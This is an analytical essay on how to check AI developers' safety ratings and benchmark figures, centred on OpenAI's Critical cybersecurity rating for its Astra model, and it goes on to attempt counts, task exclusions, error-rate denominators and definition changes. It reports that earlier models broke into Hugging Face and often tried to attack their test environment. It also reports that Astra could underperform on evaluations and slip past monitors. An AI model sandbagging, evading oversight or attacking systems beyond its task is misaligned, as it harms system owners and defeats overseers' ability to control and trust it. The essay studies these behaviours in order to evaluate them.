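On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the threshold as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

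OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

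OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. The expert tests it described involved one browser and one operating system, and it could have said that two systems are not "many". It could also have pointed to the version most customers would get, which refuses more requests. The published results came from a version with access to advanced security features that OpenAI planned to give only to selected users. OpenAI made neither argument, and it had begun acting on the threshold 25 days earlier, when it could not yet say that Astra had reached it.

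The rating also led OpenAI to pause all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Many of these tasks were still on hold on 18 August.

Some of the delay came from OpenAI's response to its models breaking into Hugging Face. The company says it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. It kept its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. The company did not say when it had originally meant to release Astra, so outsiders cannot work out how many days of the delay the rating caused.

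OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after first saying that it could not rule the rating out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows such a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In 2025, the critical guide to the framework noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore had a fixed public threshold for the rating, but it worked out many of the safeguards in the same weeks that it judged whether they were good enough.

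OpenAI published both favorable and unfavorable evidence about those safeguards. In one set of tests, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When instructed to, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks too. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

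Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests that try to trick models into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI designed its fixed set of trick prompts to defeat earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. If Sol's 59 percent comes from such prompts, Astra's improvement looks larger than it would on attacks designed against Astra.

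OpenAI may also have given a high rating partly for the publicity, and a low one would have been hard to defend after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Still, the main point is that a developer applied its highest threshold to its own best model and accepted delays as a result. OpenAI did something similar in November when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticizes OpenAI, gave it credit for "admitting this rather than dodging" but doubted that its safeguards would be enough if it mattered most. The pressure Karnofsky describes is real, but a developer can resist it, at least when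 the evidence is strong and outsiders are already watching.

### The framework rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the final rating, news outlets reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023. The timing raises the suspicion that OpenAI changed the threshold while it was rating Astra, which would make the rating hard to interpret.

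OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December. In its announcement, it said only that it "will evolve" the framework. The Critical threshold it quoted on 1 September had the same two conditions as the one it quoted on 7 August. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still used the same three categories and the High and Critical levels.

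OpenAI changed its practice in August. Its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, and had not covered every test in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that model could do.

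From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools. By 18 August, it also required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol were trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluated with tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It also isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet.

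These substantial changes make OpenAI's rules stricter in practice than the published framework. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors. Constantin describes this as "a fifth of the machine", but the 20 percent is relative only to the monitored work. If that work took up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total.

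Practices that are not in the framework are also easier to drop. When the new text appears, readers can check whether it includes the August requirements and whether the Critical threshold has changed. If the threshold has changed, OpenAI could make the ratings comparable by publishing the rating Astra would have had under the new wording.

### What to check

A check of a safety rating starts with the policy text that was in force when the developer decided on the rating. That text may differ from the one on the developer's website today, or even the one posted on the day of the release. Someone who opened Anthropic's policy on the day Opus 4 came out would have found the new security standard and might not have known that a stricter one was in force nine days earlier. If the developer gives no decision date, the release date is the best substitute, and any change in the preceding weeks should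 be examined more closely.

| Model | Change or new reading | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | No thresholds for persuasion | 1 day before release |
| Claude Opus 4 | Security standard leaves out some employees | 8 days before release |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Coding model exempt from the dishonesty limit | Unclear, but xAI published the limit about 7 days before release |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | Older evaluations still apply | After release, in reply to a question |
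| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards required only with long-range autonomy | At release or later |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | The Critical threshold had been public for more than a year |

A short interval means that the developer probably knew a good deal about the model when it changed the rule. It does not show that the change was wrong, and the reasons for a revision need a separate test. With Astra, OpenAI had settled the wording long before it had any test results that the wording could be made to fit.

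The next step is to find out exactly which version of the model the developer tested and whether it is the version released. If the developer says a limit does not apply, the framework should have included that exemption before the test. Otherwise, the model should count as having failed the limit, and the developer's explanation should be judged separately. Under this rule, Grok Code Fast 1 counts as having exceeded the limit by 21.9 points, and xAI has offered a reason.

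A reader can then compare what the framework requires for that rating with what the system card says the developer did. The summary at the front of the card may not be enough, as the GPT-5.3-Codex report showed. It also helps to check whether the duty has a second condition, and whether anyone can test for it. If a duty depends on an ability that the developer can't measure, a reader can't assume that the safeguards are in place.

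Many duties depend on a judgement that readers can't check, such as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Readers can still check whether the developer described the safeguards, reported the tests they failed as well as those they passed, and said what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI did the first two for Astra. Its September announcement did not say what refusal rate or monitoring result would have been too low for release, so readers can confirm that OpenAI applied safeguards but not how close the decision was.

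## Checking capability and productivity figures: attempts, exclusions and denominators

Outsiders can often recalculate a benchmark score or a failure rate if they know the counts behind it, but they can rarely do this for a safety rating, because it depends on a judgement. The same model on the same questions can have an error rate of 24 or 59 percent, depending on what the developer divides by.

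### How many attempts count

If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 30 percent, five tries give the 83 percent in the earlier example. Smaller probabilities grow proportionally faster. An attack that gets past a model's safeguards 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of working at least once in 100 tries.

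| Chance on each try | 5 tries | 32 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 28% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 81% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A developer therefore looks better if it counts many attempts when measuring ability and only one when measuring attacks. Suppose a developer gives its model five tries at each programming task and each attacker one try, and reports that the model solves 83 percent of the tasks and resists 99 percent of the attackers. With one try at each task and 100 tries for each attacker, the same model solves 30 percent of the tasks and resists 37 percent of the attackers.

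The right number of attempts to count depends on who is using the model and whether they can recognize a success. The five-try score suits a programmer who can run a model five times and keep the version that passes good automatic tests, but not someone with a medical question who can't tell which of five answers is correct. For a company that needs every run to work, the relevant figure is much lower, because a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time gets five runs in a row right only 59 percent of the time.

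Attackers are closer to the programmer's position because they can see at once whether the model refused and can try again until the developer blocks the account. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) uses attack success rate as its main measure in tests where malicious tools or users try to hijack the model, for example to send email or leak private data. To interpret any such rate, a reader needs to know how many tries the tester allowed before counting an attack as failed.

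Tries are rarely independent in practice, which makes it hard to convert between single-try and multiple-try scores. If a model has a 60 percent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its single-try score is 30 percent, but five tries raise it only to 49 percent. Uneven results are less reassuring for attacks, because an attacker can switch prompts. If 10 of 1,000 attack prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating one prompt gains the attacker nothing, but someone who tries 100 different prompts has about a 65 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then share it.

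A difference in the number of attempts doesn't always favour the developer that publishes the comparison. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* notes that Google's result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad comes from a single attempt, while competitors' results from the site MathArena are "best of 32". Google also used the highest MathArena result available for xAI's Grok 4. If anything, these details make Google's result more impressive.

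Even so, these labels need careful reading. On MathArena, "best of 32" meant that a model wrote 32 answers and chose one itself, and human judges graded that one. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time would almost certainly have a correct answer among the 32, but if it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, it would still score 30 percent. Deep Think gives one answer, but it explores several lines of reasoning first. The fairest comparison would hold the amount of computation fixed, not the number of answers.

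### Which version took the test

A developer can also try several versions of a model and publish the best one's result. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that users give the same prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the more helpful answer. The votes produce an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess. On the standard Elo scale, users are expected to prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64 percent of the time.

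When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena leaderboard, enough for second place. Meta had obtained the score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. The announcement mentioned the experimental version only in a note that was easy to miss. The downloadable model later ranked around 32nd on the same leaderboard.

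LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, said that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy was not what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also added the downloadable model to the ranking and said it was updating its policies to prevent similar confusion. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. Meta's limited disclosure counts against it having meant to conceal the switch, but customers could still learn little from the score about the model they could use.

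Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticized the leaderboard's rules. Chatbot Arena had let a small group of preferred developers test many versions privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Singh and colleagues also entered several versions on the real leaderboard and found that doing so could give a developer an advantage even when the models were identical.

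If the models are identical, the whole advantage comes from luck. If random variation in the votes typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of ten identical models will score about 15 points too high on average. The published scores are then a biased sample of the scores that the leaderboard measured.

But if the versions really differ, choosing the best one is ordinary product development. To gain 100 points by picking the best of ten versions, a developer would need their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, assuming a normal distribution. Unless there were very few votes, most of that spread would come from real differences between the versions. The developer would deserve most of the gain, as long as it released the version it picked.

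LMArena kept private testing and made a related argument for it in its reply, saying that any developer could submit more models and that it was not unfair to others if one chose to run more tests. This is a reasonable defence of choosing between versions, but luck can still inflate the chosen version's score. A leaderboard can remove that effect by discarding the votes from private testing and scoring the released model on new ones. It helps readers to know how many versions the developer tried and whether the published score comes from the one customers get.

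A model's safety results can also change with its settings, even when its name and weights stay the same. xAI found that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) included a policy on refusals. A business that builds a product on the model with its own system prompt can't assume that the product will refuse harmful requests as often.

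### Which tasks the developer leaves out

In February 2026, for example, OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and published its reasons. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks based on real bug reports in public software. The model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by asking experts to review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and filter out the faulty ones.

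OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had other problems.

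If nobody could properly solve those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Some of this apparent slowdown may have occurred because models were approaching that limit.

OpenAI could have removed the 82 faulty tasks and recalculated every model's score. A model that had solved 400 of the 500 tasks, none of them among the 82, would have gone from 80 to 95.7 percent. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If a model's 400 successes included 31 of the faulty tasks, its new score would be 369 out of 418, or 88.3 percent. Removing the same tasks can therefore raise two models' scores and also change the gap between them.

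The 31 successes suggested a second problem, that models remembered parts of the tasks. In one, GPT-5.2's reasoning included information from the release notes for the later software version that introduced the parameter the tests required. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. Removing faulty tasks would not have solved this, so abandoning the benchmark made more sense than republishing the scores on a smaller set.

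The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model often failed them. Such tasks are more likely to have faults that make them impossible. Tests that wrongly accept a bad fix are more likely among the tasks that models pass, most of which the audit did not cover. If a developer reviews only its model's failures and drops the faulty tasks, its score can only go up. So when a score rises after an exclusion, it is worth checking whether anyone reviewed the successes as carefully.

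OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200.

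Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3 percent is about 587 tasks, but only 531 remain after subtracting the 200 that the agents' review found broken. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 if the human reviewers were right. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or reproduced a memorized answer. Removing every broken task could therefore raise or lower a model's score, including Anthropic's 80.0 percent for Fable 5 on this benchmark.

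OpenAI had some interest in these decisions, since it sells one of the products the benchmarks compare. But it named specific faulty tasks that outsiders could look up, advised every developer to make the same change, and reversed itself when its own replacement turned out to be flawed. It also said it uses such scores in safety decisions. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than overstating its capability if the score helps decide whether the model needs safeguards.

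Leaving out easy questions, by contrast, lowers scores. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, removed questions from its factual knowledge test that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models' scores fell. The page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows the old and new scores side by side and explains that the questions changed, not the models' abilities. The company also compared scores on public and private questions, since a model that had memorized the public ones would do better on them. Across 86 models, the average difference was only 0.2 points.

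### What the errors are divided by

Suppose a model faces 1,000 factual questions. It gets 600 right, gets 236 wrong and declines to answer the other 164. There are at least three ways to state its error rate:

| Divide the 236 wrong answers by | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the questions | 1,000 | 24% |
| The questions the model tried to answer | 836 | 28% |
| The questions the model did not get right | 400 | 59% |

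The first rate suits someone who wants to know how often a question will lead to a wrong answer. The second is better for a user who already has an answer and is deciding whether to trust it. The third describes whether the model guesses or declines when it lacks the information to answer.

Artificial Analysis uses the third kind of error rate for its "hallucination rate" (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). The total includes wrong, partly correct and declined answers. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a declined one. A measure of guessing is useful, but "hallucination rate" sounds like the first or second kind of error rate, and people have read it that way.

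Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but the two figures add up to 142 percent, so they can't both be shares of the same total. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right. The model was therefore wrong on 88 percent of the remaining 46 percent, or about 40 percent of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives about 14, close to the 13 that the article reports for the test's overall score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. The Decoder correctly interpreted the 88 percent as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

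This kind of rate can also get worse when a model gets better. If the model in the table learns the answers to 100 questions that it used to decline, it now has 700 right, 236 wrong and 64 declined. It makes as many mistakes as before, but its hallucination rate rises from 59 to 79 percent because the base has shrunk from 400 to 300. A law firm's PEP can rise in the same way when the firm has fewer owners, but here the increase makes the figure look worse.

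A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The paper *Why language models hallucinate* notes that a model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know." Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4 percent, but is not among the top three on the overall score. Both can be true only if it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so combining it with accuracy or the hallucination rate shows how often a model was right and how often it was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68 percent and an overall score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and its hallucination rate must be about 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 percent and an overall score of 54, which implies about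 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. A customer who can check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets more right, but one who can't would probably be safer with Carbon because it is wrong much less often.

Exclusions affect the three rates differently. If the tester drops 100 easy questions that the model in the table had answered correctly, its accuracy falls from 60 to 56 percent and its wrong answers rise from 24 to 26 percent of all questions. The 59 percent rate stays the same because its denominator excludes correct answers. Readers can calculate all three rates from the counts of correct, wrong, partly correct and declined answers, so a table of counts is more useful than any one rate.

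### What share of the work AI does

Developers now publish figures for how much of their own work AI does. These are even easier to misread because they differ in what counts as work and what counts as AI doing it.

In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, attributes the figure to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for selling shares to the public. Daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

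Anthropic has also published a much lower figure. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Google DeepMind's figure seems to conflict with Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code.

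| Figure | Unit | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 90% | Contributions to the codebase | Claude wrote the code |
| Anthropic, 26% | Research and development work | Claude led the work, with human supervision |
| Google DeepMind, about 88% | Code changes | A human steered or contributed |

One company could truthfully report figures like all three. Suppose AI writes 92 of 100 code changes and people write the other 8. People also choose the goal or correct the course for 80 of the changes AI writes. AI then writes 92 percent of the changes, and people are involved in 88 percent (the 80 they guide plus the 8 they write). It would therefore be wrong to subtract DeepMind's 88 percent from 100 and conclude that AI does 12 percent of the work there, compared with over 90 percent at Anthropic.

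Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude can therefore write nearly all of the code while people still direct most of the work. The sessions date from October 2025 to April 2026, so the balance may have shifted since.

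The 26 percent figure depends on what "led" means and who rates the projects. Anthropic used ratings from its own models, and a different rater might set the cutoff elsewhere. A cutoff can also make gradual change look sudden. If "led" meant doing more than half of a project, and Claude's share of a typical project grew from 45 to 55 percent, many projects would start to count as led by Claude at once. Law firm partners near The American Lawyer's 50 percent cutoff can change category in the same way. The growth since February may well be real, but Claude's actual contribution may have grown less than the rise from 1 to 26 percent suggests.

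The share of code written by AI also depends on the unit counted. If AI writes 50 changes of 180 lines each and people write 50 changes of 20 lines each, AI has written 50 percent of the changes and 90 percent of the lines. Generated tests and boilerplate can add many lines.

The denominator often changes as journalists pass a figure on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code the company merged into production at more than 80 percent as of May 2026. The State of AI traced how someone had turned this figure about code into a claim that 80 percent of the company's engineers had moved to agents. LeMagIT's headline on the later figure, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), makes a smaller change. It refers to Claude's code, whereas the filing was about Anthropic's codebase, which presumably contains much else.

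None of these shares measures how much faster the research goes. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

These statements are consistent if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose it takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time, and the rest goes on choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding 45 times faster and changes nothing else, a project that took 100 days now takes about 61, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even with instant coding, the speed-up would be only 1.67 times. For a much larger speed-up, AI would have to help with the other 60 days of work as well.

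The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The experiment covered only difficult points, so the 64 percent can't be applied to all research decisions, many of which are routine.

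DeepMind's own statements need similar care. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved. Kavukcuoglu's remark about recursive self-improvement came in an interview the following month, and The News International connected it with a faster launch schedule. Both could be accurate, since a lab can launch models more often without improving them faster. But an investor who read only the interview would get quite a different impression from a regulator who read only the safety report.

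More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *A 50-year-old economics law explains why AI tokenmaxxing...*, Lopopolo (2026) reports on a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Coding agents led to a 741 percent increase in lines of code but only a 20 percent increase in software releases, so developers were writing about seven times as much code per release.

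Releases are an imperfect measure too. A release may contain more features than it used to, and some of the extra code may be useful tests or part of unfinished projects. A 20 percent rise in releases would still be a substantial gain for a technology this new. But the study is a good reason not to read Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code per engineer as a 45-fold increase in what its engineers achieve. Measuring that would require a count of something the company wanted to finish, such as completed experiments or working features, defined the same way in 2024 and 2026.

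## Testing whether a figure moved because its definition moved

When a developer changes a definition and then reports a better figure, the improvement may come from the model, the definition, or both. Anyone with the results for individual test items can find out which by scoring the old and new models under both definitions.

Suppose a developer tests its models on 1,000 risky requests. It calls 800 of them core prompts, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should refuse them. The other 200 are borderline, such as a question about poisons that might come from a novelist. The old model fails 16 core prompts and 24 borderline ones, so the developer reports a failure rate of 4.0 percent. The new model fails 20 core prompts and 24 borderline ones, but the developer now reports borderline prompts separately, so its headline rate covers only the core prompts and is 2.5 percent. The headline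 rate has fallen by 1.5 points even though the new model failed four more prompts.

### Saving both definitions

The check starts with a dated copy of the definition the developer used for each figure. For a safety test, that means the list of prompts, the number of attempts, the model's settings, the grader's instructions and which prompts count toward the headline figure. The grader's instructions are easy to overlook. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a study of tests that try to trick models into harmful answers, notes that researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether an attack succeeded, so two reports can use the same words for different measurements.

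A policy's text can change while its version number stays the same. Zhu's archive of safety frameworks includes nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, and two of those replacements changed the substance of a commitment. Zhu stored every file with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a reader who keeps the hash can later check whether the text has changed. A reader who didn't save the earlier version may find it in the Internet Archive, which supplied 14 of Zhu's files.

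Comparing the old and new texts is safer than relying on the developer's summary of the changes. Zhu traced one small revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes. Anthropic's marked-up copy showed all five, but its version history and changelog did not fully identify two of them. The marked-up copy was harder to use, however, because it contained 15 edits, six of them purely editorial, and readers had to work out which ones mattered.

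### Getting the counts behind the percentages

A reader then needs the number of prompts, failures and exclusions in each category, for both models. Sometimes the published percentages are enough. If the developer in the example reports that the new model failed 12 percent of the borderline prompts, its failure rate under the old definition is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 12, or 4.4 percent.

The old model's split between core and borderline failures may be harder to find, because the developer had no reason to report it in the earlier system card. Without it, the old model's failure rate under the new definition could be anywhere from zero, if all 40 failures were on borderline prompts, to 5 percent, if all were on core prompts. The reader would know that the overall failure rate had risen, but not whether the new model was better or worse on core prompts.

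A ratio can change because of its numerator or its denominator, so it helps to plot the two separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this for an English hospital trust whose mortality ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. The ratio divides actual deaths by the number a statistical model predicts for those patients, then multiplies by 100. Actual deaths had been stable, so predicted deaths must have fallen by about 16 percent, either because the patients were less ill or because the hospital recorded their illnesses less fully.

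### Scoring both models under both definitions

With the counts, a reader can fill in four figures:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition (all 1,000 prompts) | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| New definition (800 core prompts) | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The published comparison is between the 4.0 and the 2.5, so both the model and the definition change. The new model does slightly worse in each row, where the definition is constant. In each column, applying the new definition to the same outputs lowers the failure rate by about two points.

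OpenAI publishes enough to do this for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that long answers tend to score higher, so the company now deducts points from answers of more than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives scores with and without this adjustment. It reports that the adjusted score rose from 56.5 for GPT-5.5 to 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The unadjusted score fell from 58.4 to 55.6 because the newer model's answers were about a quarter shorter. A reader who places no value on brevity can use the unadjusted scores and conclude that the model got worse.

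Health statisticians faced a larger version of the problem when US states added a checkbox to death certificates, between 2003 and 2017, to show whether a woman had recently been pregnant. Reported maternal deaths rose. According to *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends* (Rossen, Womack and colleagues, 2020), statisticians recoded deaths from 2015 and 2016 without the checkbox and counted only about a third as many maternal deaths. Earlier studies had compared different groups of states over different years, and attributed between 31 and 90 percent of the rise to the new certificate. Recoding the same deaths avoids that kind of disagreement. After allowing for the checkbox, Rossen and colleagues found no significant change in the maternal death rate from 1999 to 2017.

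They also looked at girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, because the checkbox doesn't affect how statisticians classify deaths in those groups. If deaths from causes such as injury had changed there when a state adopted the new certificate, something besides the checkbox would have been responsible. The core prompts in the example can serve the same purpose, because leaving borderline prompts out of the headline figure cannot change which core prompts the old model failed. If the developer scores the old model again and its core failures rise from 16 to 25, the grader or the settings have probably changed too.

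### Splitting the change into definition and performance

The 1.5-point fall has two possible splits, depending on whether the calculation changes the definition or the model first.

| Order of the calculation | Effect of the definition | Effect of the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition first | −2.0 (4.0 to 2.0) | +0.5 (2.0 to 2.5) | −1.5 |
| Model first | −1.9 (4.4 to 2.5) | +0.4 (4.0 to 4.4) | −1.5 |

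The splits differ because the new model's four extra failures are 0.5 percent of 800 prompts but only 0.4 percent of 1,000. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) gives the general formula. Let f(m, d) be the failure rate of model m under definition d, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The two orders differ by an interaction term:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

Here the term is 2.5 − 4.4 − 2.0 + 4.0, or 0.1 points, so the order hardly matters. In either order, the new definition accounts for more than the whole fall, and the model's performance pushed the figure up slightly.

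The order in which the two changes are made can matter much more. Suppose the new model had failed 12 core prompts and 34 borderline ones. Its headline figure would be 1.5 percent, down 2.5 points. Changing the definition first attributes −2.0 points to the definition and −0.5 to the model, so the model seems to have improved. Changing the model first attributes +0.6 points to the model and −3.1 to the definition, so the model seems to have got worse. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) describes similar reversals in a method economists use to explain gaps between groups.

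A common solution is to average the results from the two orders, which gives the Shapley value, a way of dividing a total among several causes. In the original example, the averages are −1.95 for the definition and +0.45 for the model. In the altered one, the model's effect averages +0.05, which is close to zero even though the model handled core prompts better and borderline prompts worse. Someone deciding whether to use the model would want to know both. When a model improves under one order but not the other, it is better to report the four figures than an average.

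### Whether the change in performance is larger than chance

The new model failed 20 core prompts and the old one 16. If the prompts are a sample of the requests a model might receive, the standard error of the difference between the two failure rates is about 0.74 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.5-point rise therefore runs from about −1.0 to +2.0 points, so the new model could be somewhat better or considerably worse.

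Both models answered the same prompts, which allows a more sensitive comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question as well as by their averages. For pass-or-fail results, one way to do this is the exact McNemar test, which OpenAI uses in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. The test uses only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the model that failed each of these prompts.

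The result depends on how many failures the models share. If the new model failed the same 16 core prompts as the old one plus four more, the models would differ on only those four prompts, all to the new model's disadvantage. The chance of a split that lopsided between equally good models is 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5 percent. If the models had no failures in common, they would differ on 36 prompts, with the new model failing 20 and the old one 16. The chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 62 percent. Even the first case, which gives the strongest evidence of a difference, does not meet the usual 5 percent standard.

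A smaller fall can be stronger evidence than a bigger one. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of safe responses fell by 7.7 points on hateful content and by 5.1 points on sexual content. OpenAI found only the fall on sexual content statistically significant. Statistical significance depends on the number of prompts and how often the two models disagree, as well as on the size of the fall.

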